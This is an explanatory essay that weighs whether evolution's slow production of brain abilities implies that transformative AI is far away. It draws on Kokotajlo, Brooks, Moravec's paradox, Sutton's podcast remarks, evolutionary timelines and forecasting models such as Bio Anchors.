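# Does slow brain evolution mean that transformative AI is far away?

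## The argument and the terms it uses

Brains are the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and they still do some things that machines do badly or not at all. Many people conclude that AI able to change the world must therefore be far away. That is a claim about AI timelines, meaning estimates of when such AI will arrive, and people make it about many different properties of the brain. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, wrote out the common pattern in order to criticise it. In numbered form it runs:

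1. Brains have some feature X.
2. X matters to how brains work.
3. Nobody knows how to build X into an AI system.
4. Evolution took a long time to produce X.
5. So transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is not near.

X is a placeholder. A friend who read Kokotajlo's draft suggested several candidates, including the growth of new neurons, the brain's ability to reassign its parts after damage, and the chemistry inside and around its cells. Kokotajlo's own worked example is people's ability to learn from little experience. Whichever candidate is used, the argument depends mostly on premise 4. The first three premises show only that something is missing, and engineers sometimes supply a missing thing within a year or two. The reason to expect a longer wait this time is that evolution's search took so long. The premises support line 5 but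 don't entail it, so the dispute is over how much they should change anyone's estimate.

A squirrel that finds a feeder empty tries the next garden, and the next day it starts there. It learns as it goes, with no separate period of training, an ability that AI researchers call continual learning. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn by trial, error and reward), Dwarkesh Patel remarked that all mammals have this ability and AI systems do not. Sutton thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only "a small veneer on the surface". Neither man argued from the length of evolution, but it is natural to go on to infer that if mammals have had this ability for some 200 million years and the best laboratories cannot build it,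 transformative AI is unlikely to be only a few years away.

### Evolution as a search

Natural selection requires that organisms differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some leave more offspring than others. Biologists call an organism's success in leaving offspring its fitness. Each generation tests many slightly different designs. Those that reproduce more make up a larger share of the next generation, and small changes accumulate over generations. Programmers can copy this procedure in programs called genetic algorithms. Evolution can therefore be seen as a search through possible inherited designs, and its power depends on how many generations it runs for, how large the populations are, and which traits increase fitness.

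Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, cite a very rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived in the history of the Earth (10³⁰ is a 1 followed by thirty zeros). About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, whereas fewer than ten million humans lived at any one time before farming. Evolution is slow enough that even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can need hundreds of generations to take over a laboratory population of bacteria, as Ege Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*.

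Evolution selects for fitness, however, not intelligence, so only some of the selection over the past four billion years acted on the brain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires a brain that uses more energy or a slower childhood, and that where predators kill most animals young, an ability to learn has little time to make up for these disadvantages. Much selection also had no bearing on thought, such as that driven by the contest between immune systems and parasites.

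### Neural networks and scaling

The AI systems at issue are artificial neural networks. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. Over a huge number of examples, these small adjustments give the network a skill. The size of a network is its number of parameters.

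Erdil describes the brain in the same terms, as a network of around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, with each synapse roughly equivalent to one parameter. The friend who commented on Kokotajlo's draft, however, suspected that brains learn by some rule other than backpropagation, and that a diagram of neurons and connection strengths might be too coarse to capture what a brain computes. In Erdil's view, training corresponds to what happens within one lifetime. DNA holds far too little information to list the strengths of a brain's connections, so evolution selected how to design and train the network, and experience set the strengths.

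Scaling means making networks larger and training them for longer, usually on more data, in the expectation that they will improve, as they have so far. Kokotajlo treats size and training time as the key variables for AI, the few quantities that decide when a technology becomes possible. When he wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Erdil estimates that by the end of 2024, leading systems matched or exceeded the brain in training computation and had learned from far more data.

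Premise 3 is ambiguous about scaling. "Nobody knows how to build X" might mean that present networks lack X but larger ones will have it, or that no amount of size and training will produce X without some new idea. Only the second reading gives much support to the conclusion, and people usually state the premise without saying which they mean.

### What makes AI transformative

The term in the conclusion comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left too much to judgment and added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would be enough:

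- AI that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

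All three describe effects or the capacity to cause them. Karnofsky wanted to judge how much AI might matter compared with other causes a funder could support, so he could set aside whether a machine would have consciousness or emotions. His term therefore covers more than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify even if it could do little else.

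The threshold for transformative AI is higher than readers have tended to assume. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who met the definition pictured something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates several levels of transformation because the word is loose, and AI could alter society a great deal while still falling well short of Karnofsky's comparison.

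Defining transformative AI by its effects leaves a gap in the argument. Premise 2 is that X matters to how brains work, but the conclusion is about a machine that might achieve its effects with a handful of abilities. Karnofsky expected there to be many ways to build such a machine, some of which wouldn't require reproducing most of what a brain does. The gap would be much smaller if the conclusion were about a complete artificial human.

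### When the steps happened

The dates that premise 4 needs for the older steps come partly from fossils and partly from molecular clocks. Molecular clocks use the number of genetic differences between the living descendants of two lineages to estimate when the lineages split, with fossils of known age used to set the rate of genetic change.

- First life: about 4 billion years ago. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds abundant signs of life in rocks from 3.5 billion years ago onward and tenuous ones at 3.8 to 3.7 billion. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024) uses a molecular clock to place the ancestor of everything now living at about 4.2 billion years, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.
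- First nervous systems: somewhere between 750 and 580 million years ago. According to *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*, neurons first appeared in the common ancestor of the cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and the bilaterians (most other animals, from worms to people). Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, date that ancestor to roughly 587 to 580 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, prefer older calibrations, which give central estimates of 709 to 745 million.
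- Vertebrates: a little over 500 million years ago. Carlisle and colleagues put the common ancestor of living vertebrates at about 519 to 497 million years. The oldest vertebrate fossils date from around 517 million, going by the chronology in *The hagfish genome and the evolution of vertebrates* (2024), but *A long-headed Cambrian soft-bodied vertebrate from the American Great Basin region* (2024) counts only a handful of species from the period, all soft-bodied and rare.
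- Mammals: about 200 million years ago, for animals with several of the typical traits. The mammal line parted from the reptile line 330 to 315 million years ago, according to *The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* (2024). The small near-mammals that Meiri and Levin (2022) discuss in *Revisiting life history and morphological proxies for early mammaliaform metabolic rates* lived around the boundary between the Triassic and the Jurassic. The origin of the group that includes all living mammals has no firm date.
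- The split from chimpanzees: 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), and about 7 million in *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024).
- Language: at least 135,000 years ago. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, give a date by which the capacity already existed, so it could be much older. *Communication for collaborative computation* (2023) favours an origin about half a million years ago, before our own species.

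Estimates of when nervous systems evolved differ by more than 100 million years, and the disagreement depends largely on one fossil deposit. The Weng'an beds in China are about 590 million years old and contain very well-preserved microfossils, but no definite animals. Carlisle and colleagues take this as a sign that animals with nervous systems had not yet evolved. Lole Durbin and colleagues examined a similar deposit in Mongolia, from a time when animals certainly existed, and found no definite animals there either. This considerably weakens the case for the younger date. Nervous systems may also have evolved more than once. *Alternative neural systems* (2022) argues that comb jellies, a group of gelatinous sea animals, evolved neurons independently.

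Despite this uncertainty, the overall pattern is clear, with the early stages taking far longer than the later ones. The first neurons appeared some 3.5 billion years after the first life. The human and chimpanzee lines have been separate for roughly 1/700 of the history of life, and language, even on the older estimate, has existed for about 1/8,000 of it. If a longer wait means a harder step, the squirrel's abilities were far harder to develop than grammar or algebra. But waiting time may not be a reliable measure of difficulty, partly because some transitions may have been "hard steps", so improbable that their expected wait is longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

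### Possible, or near?

Evolution also features in an argument for optimism. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent animals to birds, bats and insects, which proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In a version that Shulman and Bostrom quote, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long, and so probably will. Shulman and Bostrom's main reservation is that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce. However rarely intelligence evolves, every species able to ask how easily it evolves will find that it did so on its own planet, which they call an observation selection effect.

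That argument and the one from slowness both start from the history of brains, and people often confuse them. Evolution's success shows that human-level AI is possible, because a brain is a physical object, so a physical object can have a brain's abilities. This would be just as true if evolution had needed ten times as long. The argument from slowness is about what the length of the process implies for engineers. Someone can be certain that human-level AI is possible and still think it is centuries away, so pointing out that brains exist doesn't answer that argument. Chalmers's "before long" is a claim about timing, so the optimistic argument also needs a view about how difficult the search is. The question from here on is whether evolution's slowness is a sign that AI is far away.

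There are three main positions on this question. One holds that the abilities with the longest evolutionary history, such as perception, movement and learning from experience, are the hard part of intelligence, so most of the work remains while machines lack them. Kokotajlo holds that evolution's slowness is almost no evidence about timelines unless someone also shows that transformative AI needs something that will stay out of reach even for networks that are large enough and trained enough. Erdil takes a position between these, arguing that an ability's age, together with how strongly selection favoured it, helps predict which tasks machines will master early and which late.

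## The case that old brain abilities are the hard part of intelligence

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s, when most AI researchers were writing programs that reasoned with symbols. A programmer would describe a room as a list of named objects and relations (a box, some bananas, the fact that one was above the other), and the program would work out a plan. Brooks thought the programmer had already done the difficult part by writing the description. He first argued this in a 1987 essay. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history of that essay, quotes his complaint that researchers did all the abstraction themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search".

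In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) used how evolution "spent its time" as evidence that older abilities are the hard part of intelligence. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish only around 550 million years ago, after which "things started moving fast". Mammals came 250 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. He dated farming to 19,000 years ago, writing to less than 5,000, and expert knowledge to the last few hundred. Some of these dates are wrong (he puts mammals about 50 million years too early), but the argument depends only on the rough timeline.

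Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined that essence as the ability to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. Evolution took longest over this part, so he considered it harder. He also concluded, crediting Hans Moravec, that mobility, sharp vision and skill at survival are "a necessary basis for the development of true intelligence".

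Only the second conclusion makes this an argument about AI timelines. If walking through a wood is far harder to engineer than proving a theorem, that would delay any machine that has to walk through woods. It would also delay transformative AI that does most people's jobs, since many jobs need hands. But it would not delay a machine that changes the world by proving theorems or designing drugs on a computer. The difficulty of the old abilities implies that all transformative AI is far off only if the new abilities can't exist without them. Brooks gave no date, but he wrote that neither his approach nor the symbolic one seemed close to human-level intelligence.

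Brooks also considered the objection that, because things sped up once animals had symbols, symbols might be the key invention, and AI researchers could start there and skip the rest. He answered by comparing robots. His first robot, Allen, ran on three layers of simple behaviour. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and added up the forces to choose a direction. The second picked a random heading every ten seconds or so, and the third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Allen needed no list of named objects, yet it would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry off. Robots that planned with symbols did worse, which Brooks thought was because their symbols didn't match their sensors and motors.

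That is decent evidence about robots, but much weaker evidence about AI without a body. Etzioni made roughly this reply in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He and his colleagues built a "softbot", a program whose environment was a computer's operating system. It had to plan with incomplete information and act before its plan was finished, so it faced some of the difficulties of a real environment without having to see or move.

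### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had come to a similar view after years of work on the Stanford Cart, a robot that took five hours to cross a room. It moved a metre at a time and stopped for about fifteen minutes before each move while a mainframe processed its camera images. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the first AI programs had played games and proved theorems almost at the first attempt. Researchers then connected more powerful computers to a camera and an arm, but these systems needed luck to find a block on a table and pick it up.

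People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Reasoning tasks were easy to automate, but the perception and movement of a small child were hard. Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec's later essay *The Universal Robot* recounts that William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits while its makers were still testing it.

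Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been refining their senses and muscle control for a billion years, he wrote in 1984, and common sense for perhaps a million. Deep thinking is "little more than a parlor trick" that a few people have learned in the past few thousand years, against their natures. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he described reasoning as a thin veneer on human thought, which works only because a far older and mostly unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience in encoded form. (Erdil has since refined this explanation, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has criticised the paradox itself.)

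According to the 1984 essay, people add slowly because evolution never arranged their neurons for addition. About a thousand neurons, a hundred-millionth of the brain's total, could add a thousand numbers a second if someone rewired them as an adding circuit, which is far faster than a person can add. Evolution did arrange neurons for seeing, so a computer has to compete at vision with a large part of the brain working at close to full efficiency.

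Moravec then estimated how much computing power that would take. The eye handles about ten images a second, and he estimated that the visual part of the brain does a thousand times as much work on each image as the retina does, so vision takes 10,000 retina-sized operations a second. A typical computer of the day needed two minutes for one. He put the shortfall at a factor of 100,000 for vision and, since the whole brain is about ten times the size of the visual system, a factor of a million for the whole brain. Computer speed per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every decade, so he expected machines to match people in twenty years. He mistakenly converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million, but correcting this adds less than four years at that rate of growth.

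*Mind Children* extended the forecast from twenty years to forty, which puts the date at 2028. So Moravec, who gave the evolutionary argument its best-known form, thought human-level machines were a few decades away. He believed that the old abilities need so much computation because evolution had refined them for a billion years, but computing power was growing so fast that he expected a few decades of better hardware to be enough.

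His forecasts depended on that conversion, and the first one was wrong, since no machine matched people across the board in 2004. Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, thought that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do to support the extrapolation. He also objected to the idea of equivalence, because a spider's nervous system does only what a spider needs, while a general-purpose computer that could do the same could also do much that no spider can. That objection would make Moravec's estimate too high, if anything. Penrose didn't believe that thinking was computation, so he offered no competing date.

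### What people share with squirrels

Richard Sutton holds a similar view today, though he doesn't cite evolutionary dates. He told Patel that humans are animals, and that what they share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He also points out that "squirrels don't go to school". In his account, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things to see what works, without being shown examples of correct behaviour.

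Patel objected that this leaves out what AI researchers want to reproduce. Only humans have gone to the moon or made semiconductors, so he argued that an account of intelligence should explain what makes those feats possible. He gave an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason them all out. Young hunters copy their elders and occasionally improve a detail, so the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton accepted all of this but still called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

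Sutton may be right that the machinery humans have beyond a squirrel's is small. But it has large effects, and transformative AI is defined by its effects. Patel's question therefore matters more for this definition than Sutton's, unless that machinery cannot work without the abilities we share with squirrels.

Patel and Sutton came closest to testing this when they discussed mathematics. Patel pointed out that language models (networks trained to predict text) had already performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which hardly fits the claim that they are still far short of a squirrel's intelligence. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of planning, while the physical world "has to be learned". The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it Sutton concedes that at least one of the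 most admired human abilities can be separated quite easily from the abilities we share with other animals.

### Five kinds of nervous system

Brooks and Sutton say little about what the old layers consist of. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein have a more detailed proposal, in a 2023 paper titled *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They identify five major changes in how nervous systems process information, which Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, the press release for the paper, describes as follows:

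1. A diffuse network of nerves, as in jellyfish. It coordinates a body well and survives severe damage, but is very bad at combining information.
2. A central brain that brings the different senses together, as in worms and leeches.
3. A brain with feedback, or recurrence, in which signals loop back to earlier stages. Bees have one, and can learn abstract concepts with it.
4. Several feedback systems that also feed into one another. Birds, rats and dogs can use the same information in many ways at once, and monkeys can make simple tools.
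5. Reflection, in which a brain changes how information flows through it to suit the task. Humans have this, and it made symbolic language possible.

For these three, a transition is a change in what can evolve next. A bee's brain, for example, could not have evolved directly from a jellyfish's. Selection might favour an arrangement of nerves because it is sturdier or more efficient, and that arrangement might then happen to allow new kinds of thinking to evolve.

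The press release concludes that there is "a long way to go" before AI joins the list, and that engineers building autonomous machines could learn from jellyfish and bees. Barron points out that a bee is fully functional from the moment its wings dry. That is a fair comparison for anyone designing a small flying robot, but the release is weak as a forecast about AI in general because it doesn't explain why a machine would have to pass through the same stages. The paper's abstract is only about animals, and its central idea concerns what natural selection can reach from a given starting point. Engineers aren't tied to the same starting points. They were building artificial networks with feedback in the 1980s without first having to build a machine that worked as well as a jellyfish.

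The scheme also doesn't fit Brooks's first conclusion very well, because it treats the human step as a change in brain organisation on a par with the other four. If that is correct, the difference between people and squirrels is more than a veneer, however recently it appeared.

### Did the later abilities need the earlier ones?

Brooks's accounting has a weakness that John McCarthy had spotted a decade earlier. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years "at the lower levels", perhaps before there was even sex. As a founder of symbolic AI he was not neutral, but the dates support him. Even if life began as late as Brooks thought, it had existed for more than 2.7 billion years before the first neurons, so most of the time Brooks counted passed before any creature had nerves.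 That leaves roughly 600 to 750 million years for moving and sensing with a nervous system. This is still more than a thousand times as long as language has existed, so the first conclusion holds.

Brooks's argument is weaker for the higher skills, which he took to be simple because they appeared quickly. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) observed that people pass on information much faster through culture than through genes, and suggested that this might explain why the higher skills took such a "shockingly brief time". Farming, writing and expert knowledge spread by teaching rather than mutation, among people whose brains probably changed little. Brooks was comparing the speed of genetic evolution with the speed of cultural change, so the short time between the first farms and the first physicists is poor evidence that physics is simple.

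Kirsh also doubted that the higher skills would follow easily once the lower ones were in place. When making tea for guests, a robot of Brooks's kind might manage the pouring and stirring, since it can see from the cup and the pot what to do next. But it can't tell just from what is in view how many cups are needed or whether they will all fit on the tray. Working that out takes memory and foresight, and animals are notoriously bad at it. Kirsh therefore didn't think success with insect-like behaviour proved that the same approach would produce the higher skills.

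All of this concerns how hard the various abilities are. The second conclusion, that the early ones are necessary, needs separate support. The order in which the abilities appeared can't supply it, because that history shows one route to an ability and leaves open whether there are others. People counted on their fingers long before they did long division, and children still learn in that order, but a pocket calculator can divide without counting on fingers.

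Moravec had a better argument than the order of events. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* (1980), he noted that image-forming eyes and fairly capable brains evolved together several times, in the line leading to mammals, in birds, and in octopuses and squid. By his account, the last ancestor people share with an octopus was a sort of pre-worm with a few neurons. Yet he describes an octopus that came across a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probed it for a while, then gripped the bowl with some of its arms and the cork with another, and pulled. Plants and animals that stay in one place have produced nothing comparable. This repeated, independent appearance of similar traits, called convergent evolution, suggests that mobility and intelligence are connected by more than chance.

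However, they suggest a connection under natural selection. A clam could do almost nothing with a brilliant mind, so selection would never favor one, but people will build a computer and supply it with power whether or not it can move. As McCarthy wrote, "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He was objecting to the claim that AI should use neural networks because animals do, and his principle is sound even though neural networks turned out to be an excellent idea. Moravec's own conclusion was weaker than Brooks's claim of a "necessary basis". In 1980 he wrote that mobility might mark "one route" to intelligent machines, and four years later he still allowed that the symbolic approach could get there too.

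Moravec's paradox is further evidence against the necessity claim. If reasoning were simple only for a creature that could already move and sense, it should have been very hard to build machines that reason but can do neither, yet this turned out to be easier than building machines that see. The larger this difference in difficulty, the stronger the evidence for Brooks's first conclusion and against his second.

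A serious reply to this is that the early programs were not really reasoning in the human sense. Human reasoning may not be separable from the older abilities it grew on. In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that a novice can get by on conscious thought alone, whereas a master draws on the old sensory parts of the brain, for instance by finding a way to picture the problem. Ten years later, in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to extract only the conscious surface of thought. On this view, a chess or algebra program copies the visible part of human reasoning and leaves out most of what makes it general.

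Even Moravec didn't apply this argument to all thinking. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared calculation to small ripples on a deep and turbulent pool, which people can produce only by calming the water with intense concentration. It is "much easier to discard the pesky abyss altogether", he wrote, and do the sums on an abacus. So some thinking can be done without the old brain abilities, and the disagreement is over how much.

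One way to test whether old brain abilities are the hard part of intelligence would be to build them first and see whether abstract thought followed. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by working up from bodily experience to increasingly abstract tasks. The systems that reached gold-medal standard in mathematics were instead trained on human writing and then on practice problems, without a body at any stage.

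Sutton would say that language models have borrowed their foundation from people. He told Patel that a language model imitates people, whereas people have a model of the world. There is surely some truth in this. Someone could write "the cup fell and broke" because they had eyes and had dropped things. But engineers did not have to build that foundation. If human writing carries enough of what bodies and senses taught the people who wrote it, a machine can use the results of those 600 million years of evolution without repeating them. Anyone who claims that old brain abilities are necessary must name something that transformative AI needs and can't borrow from human writing. Sutton's candidate is learning from the consequences of one's own actions, which is a far narrower requirement than everything a squirrel can do.

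## The case that slow evolution says almost nothing about AI timelines

In January 2021, Kokotajlo replied to arguments of this kind and accepted most of their premises. He agreed that brains have important features that nobody can build into a machine, and that evolution took a very long time to produce them. But he objected that all of this would still be true if transformative AI were only a few years away, so it is little evidence either way.

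Kokotajlo asks readers to suppose that a fairly simple neural network, ten times the size of his own brain and with ten times as much training, would be enough for transformative AI. He thinks his brain would still be just as intricate, energy-efficient and puzzling to neuroscientists, because there were good reasons for evolution not to produce the big, simple version. If the brain would look the same either way, we can't use its appearance to tell whether the simple network would work.

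### How far a list of missing features should move an estimate

The standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds of "near" = old odds of "near" × P(list | near) ÷ P(list | far)

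Here "near" could mean that transformative AI arrives within ten years, and "far" that it takes longer. The list consists of brain features that matter, took evolution a long time to produce, and have no counterpart in AI. Kokotajlo didn't use the formula, but he in effect claimed that the ratio is very close to 1, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

The list would then matter little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that transformative AI is near, which is odds of 3 to 7. A neuroscientist could produce such a list with, say, 99% probability if transformative AI is far away and 95% probability if it is near. Multiplying the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, lowers the 30% to 29%. Lowering it to 18% would take a ratio of about 0.5. The neuroscientist would then have only about an even chance of finding any such features if transformative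 AI were near, which is hard to believe of an organ as complicated as the brain.

A ratio near 1 doesn't support short timelines either. It leaves people with whatever estimate they had before. Kokotajlo's positive evidence for short timelines comes from the history of flight, and he calls it weak.

Watching the list over several years could move the ratio further from 1. If transformative AI is near, engineers should be crossing items off, so a list that never got shorter would suggest that it is further away. Kokotajlo accepted something like this in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast. He said that the longer AI companies go without breakthroughs such as online learning (another name for continual learning), the more he would lean towards longer timelines. That seems right to methodical forecasters in either camp, but the evidence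 here is the pace of AI research rather than the pace of evolution.

### Why evolution would build an intricate brain anyway

Kokotajlo gives five reasons to expect a complicated brain even if a simple, larger network would do the same work.

He begins with how hard living things are to understand in general. According to an article he quotes, people who watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon guessed that the birds were drawing some "mysterious essence of upness" from the air, and few realised that air itself rises and sinks. Engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight, yet aeroplanes work. Not knowing how an animal does something is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to do the same thing another way.

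His next two reasons rest on problems that Shulman and Bostrom also noted, the energy a large brain uses and the drawbacks of a slow childhood. A brain ten times the size would also slow its owner down and make birth harder. Selection would therefore favour any instinct or specialised circuit that gave the same ability with less tissue. Engineers have to pay for electricity and chips, but childbirth doesn't limit the size of their hardware.

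An animal that needed ten times as much experience before it could breed would spend ten times as long at risk of dying first, so evolution favours some innate behaviour. An AI developer who wants more training data can often buy or generate it, and training on that data doesn't expose the model to a similar risk.

Evolution also needed little extra search to refine the brain, because it was already putting millions of individuals through millions of generations. A human designer adds a clever component because the design needs it, or at least because the benefit justifies the work. Evolution can accumulate clever components that each help only slightly, so their presence in the brain is weak evidence that intelligence depends on them.

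Kokotajlo's last reason is that most of the brain's instincts and built-in expectations, and even most of its specialised parts, may exist to steer the animal towards reproductive success and add little to its abilities. An animal with a completely blank brain might be highly capable and still leave few descendants, because nothing would make it care about reproducing.

The points about size and childhood are the most persuasive, because they involve specific constraints that animals face and engineers mostly avoid. The suggestion about goals is interesting but speculative, and instincts could easily both provide goals and help with learning. A baby born ready to attend to faces, for instance, gets both an attachment to people and a head start in learning from them.

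All five reasons also leave open whether size and experience can replace refinement. The brain would look the way it does even if they couldn't, and a plain network made ten times larger still failed. Kokotajlo's thought experiment shows that we can't infer long timelines from the brain's complexity. It doesn't show that the simple network would work, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### What a better argument would have to show

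Kokotajlo thinks people can repair the argument. As it stands, it faces two objections. Transformative AI may not need X at all, or engineers may work out how to build X soon after they have enough size and training time. A sound version has to defeat both, which means establishing two claims:

- **The necessity condition:** nobody can build transformative AI without X.
- **The achievability condition:** engineers will not obtain X soon, even when their models have ample size and training.

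Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized this argument in his newsletter. He wrote that people often solve a problem differently from evolution, so they may reach the goal without X. Anyone who argues from X must therefore explain why it is needed and why it won't arrive shortly after everything else is ready. Rejecting the argument from evolution doesn't commit anyone to short timelines. Shah agreed with Kokotajlo in rejecting it but expected transformative AI a good deal later, mainly because of how much computation he thought its training would take.

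The necessity condition is demanding because Karnofsky's definition covers research tools as well as humanlike machines. Kokotajlo adds that an agent might also be enough if it was worse than people in some ways and vastly better in others. (He also mentions persuasion tools, but concedes in a footnote that these wouldn't count under the standard definition.)

Kokotajlo judges achievability relative to the human-lifetime milestone, the point at which developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human life. A critic has to show that X would stay out of reach even after developers had passed that point by several factors of ten. He expects most features to be achievable by then, for three reasons: engineers can search through designs more efficiently than evolution did, extra size and training make the search easier, and people can think about the problem and borrow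 ideas from biology.

How long a feature took to evolve doesn't determine whether a machine needs it. It may have some bearing on whether engineers can achieve it, and Kokotajlo allows for this when he sketches what a good argument would look like, using learning from little data as his example. If engineers could find X only by trying out enormous numbers of designs, the length of evolution's search would be a reason to doubt that a modest search would succeed. So premise 4 is useful only after someone has shown that X is necessary and that engineers have no better way of finding it.

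### Can brute force replace insight?

Much of Kokotajlo's optimism about achievability comes from his view that plentiful computation can substitute for ideas. Engineers can use it to search automatically for better designs. But he thinks the more important effect is that more designs become good enough as networks get larger and train for longer, so engineers need fewer ideas to find one that works.

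Greater scale can make cruder designs workable, though it won't rescue every failed design. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful, but builders with such engines could have used crude designs that would have been hopeless with weak ones. Similarly, if a brain-sized network proves very hard to design, developers can try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training, and then increase both tenfold again.

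To illustrate this, Kokotajlo described an aircraft that anyone with a powerful enough engine could build. It was shaped like a U, with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity. The low centre of gravity would not keep it upright as intended. Expecting it to is a well-known mistake called the pendulum rocket fallacy. A hanging lamp swings back when knocked because its hook stays in place, but the aircraft's rotors tip with it and keep pushing along the same line through the craft, so nothing turns it upright again, however low the weight is. A pilot or a computer has to keep correcting it.

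Kokotajlo added a correction to the post and discussed the mistake in a later review of it. He still endorsed the overall argument, and was still pleased to have guessed, before seeing any data, that engine power per unit of weight determined when people would fly. His main regret was choosing an example that contradicted his point. The embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI is missing important insights, since people don't always know what they don't know.

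In the post, an imaginary critic complains that nobody knows how birds stay stable and steer. Kokotajlo's aircraft was meant to show that enough power would make such knowledge unnecessary, but it would have crashed for lack of that knowledge. The mistake doesn't refute the general claim, because spare power would at least let builders carry heavier control equipment and survive more clumsy attempts. Still, it shows how easily someone can feel sure that brute force will be enough while overlooking a requirement.

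The record of AI forecasting gives a better test. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers could afford that much. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with what happened and finds that her approach held up well. No sudden change of method overturned it, but he finds that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

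Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Computation contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, compared with the 1.3 or so she had expected from algorithms. When the analyst John Crox put the corrected figures into a later version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

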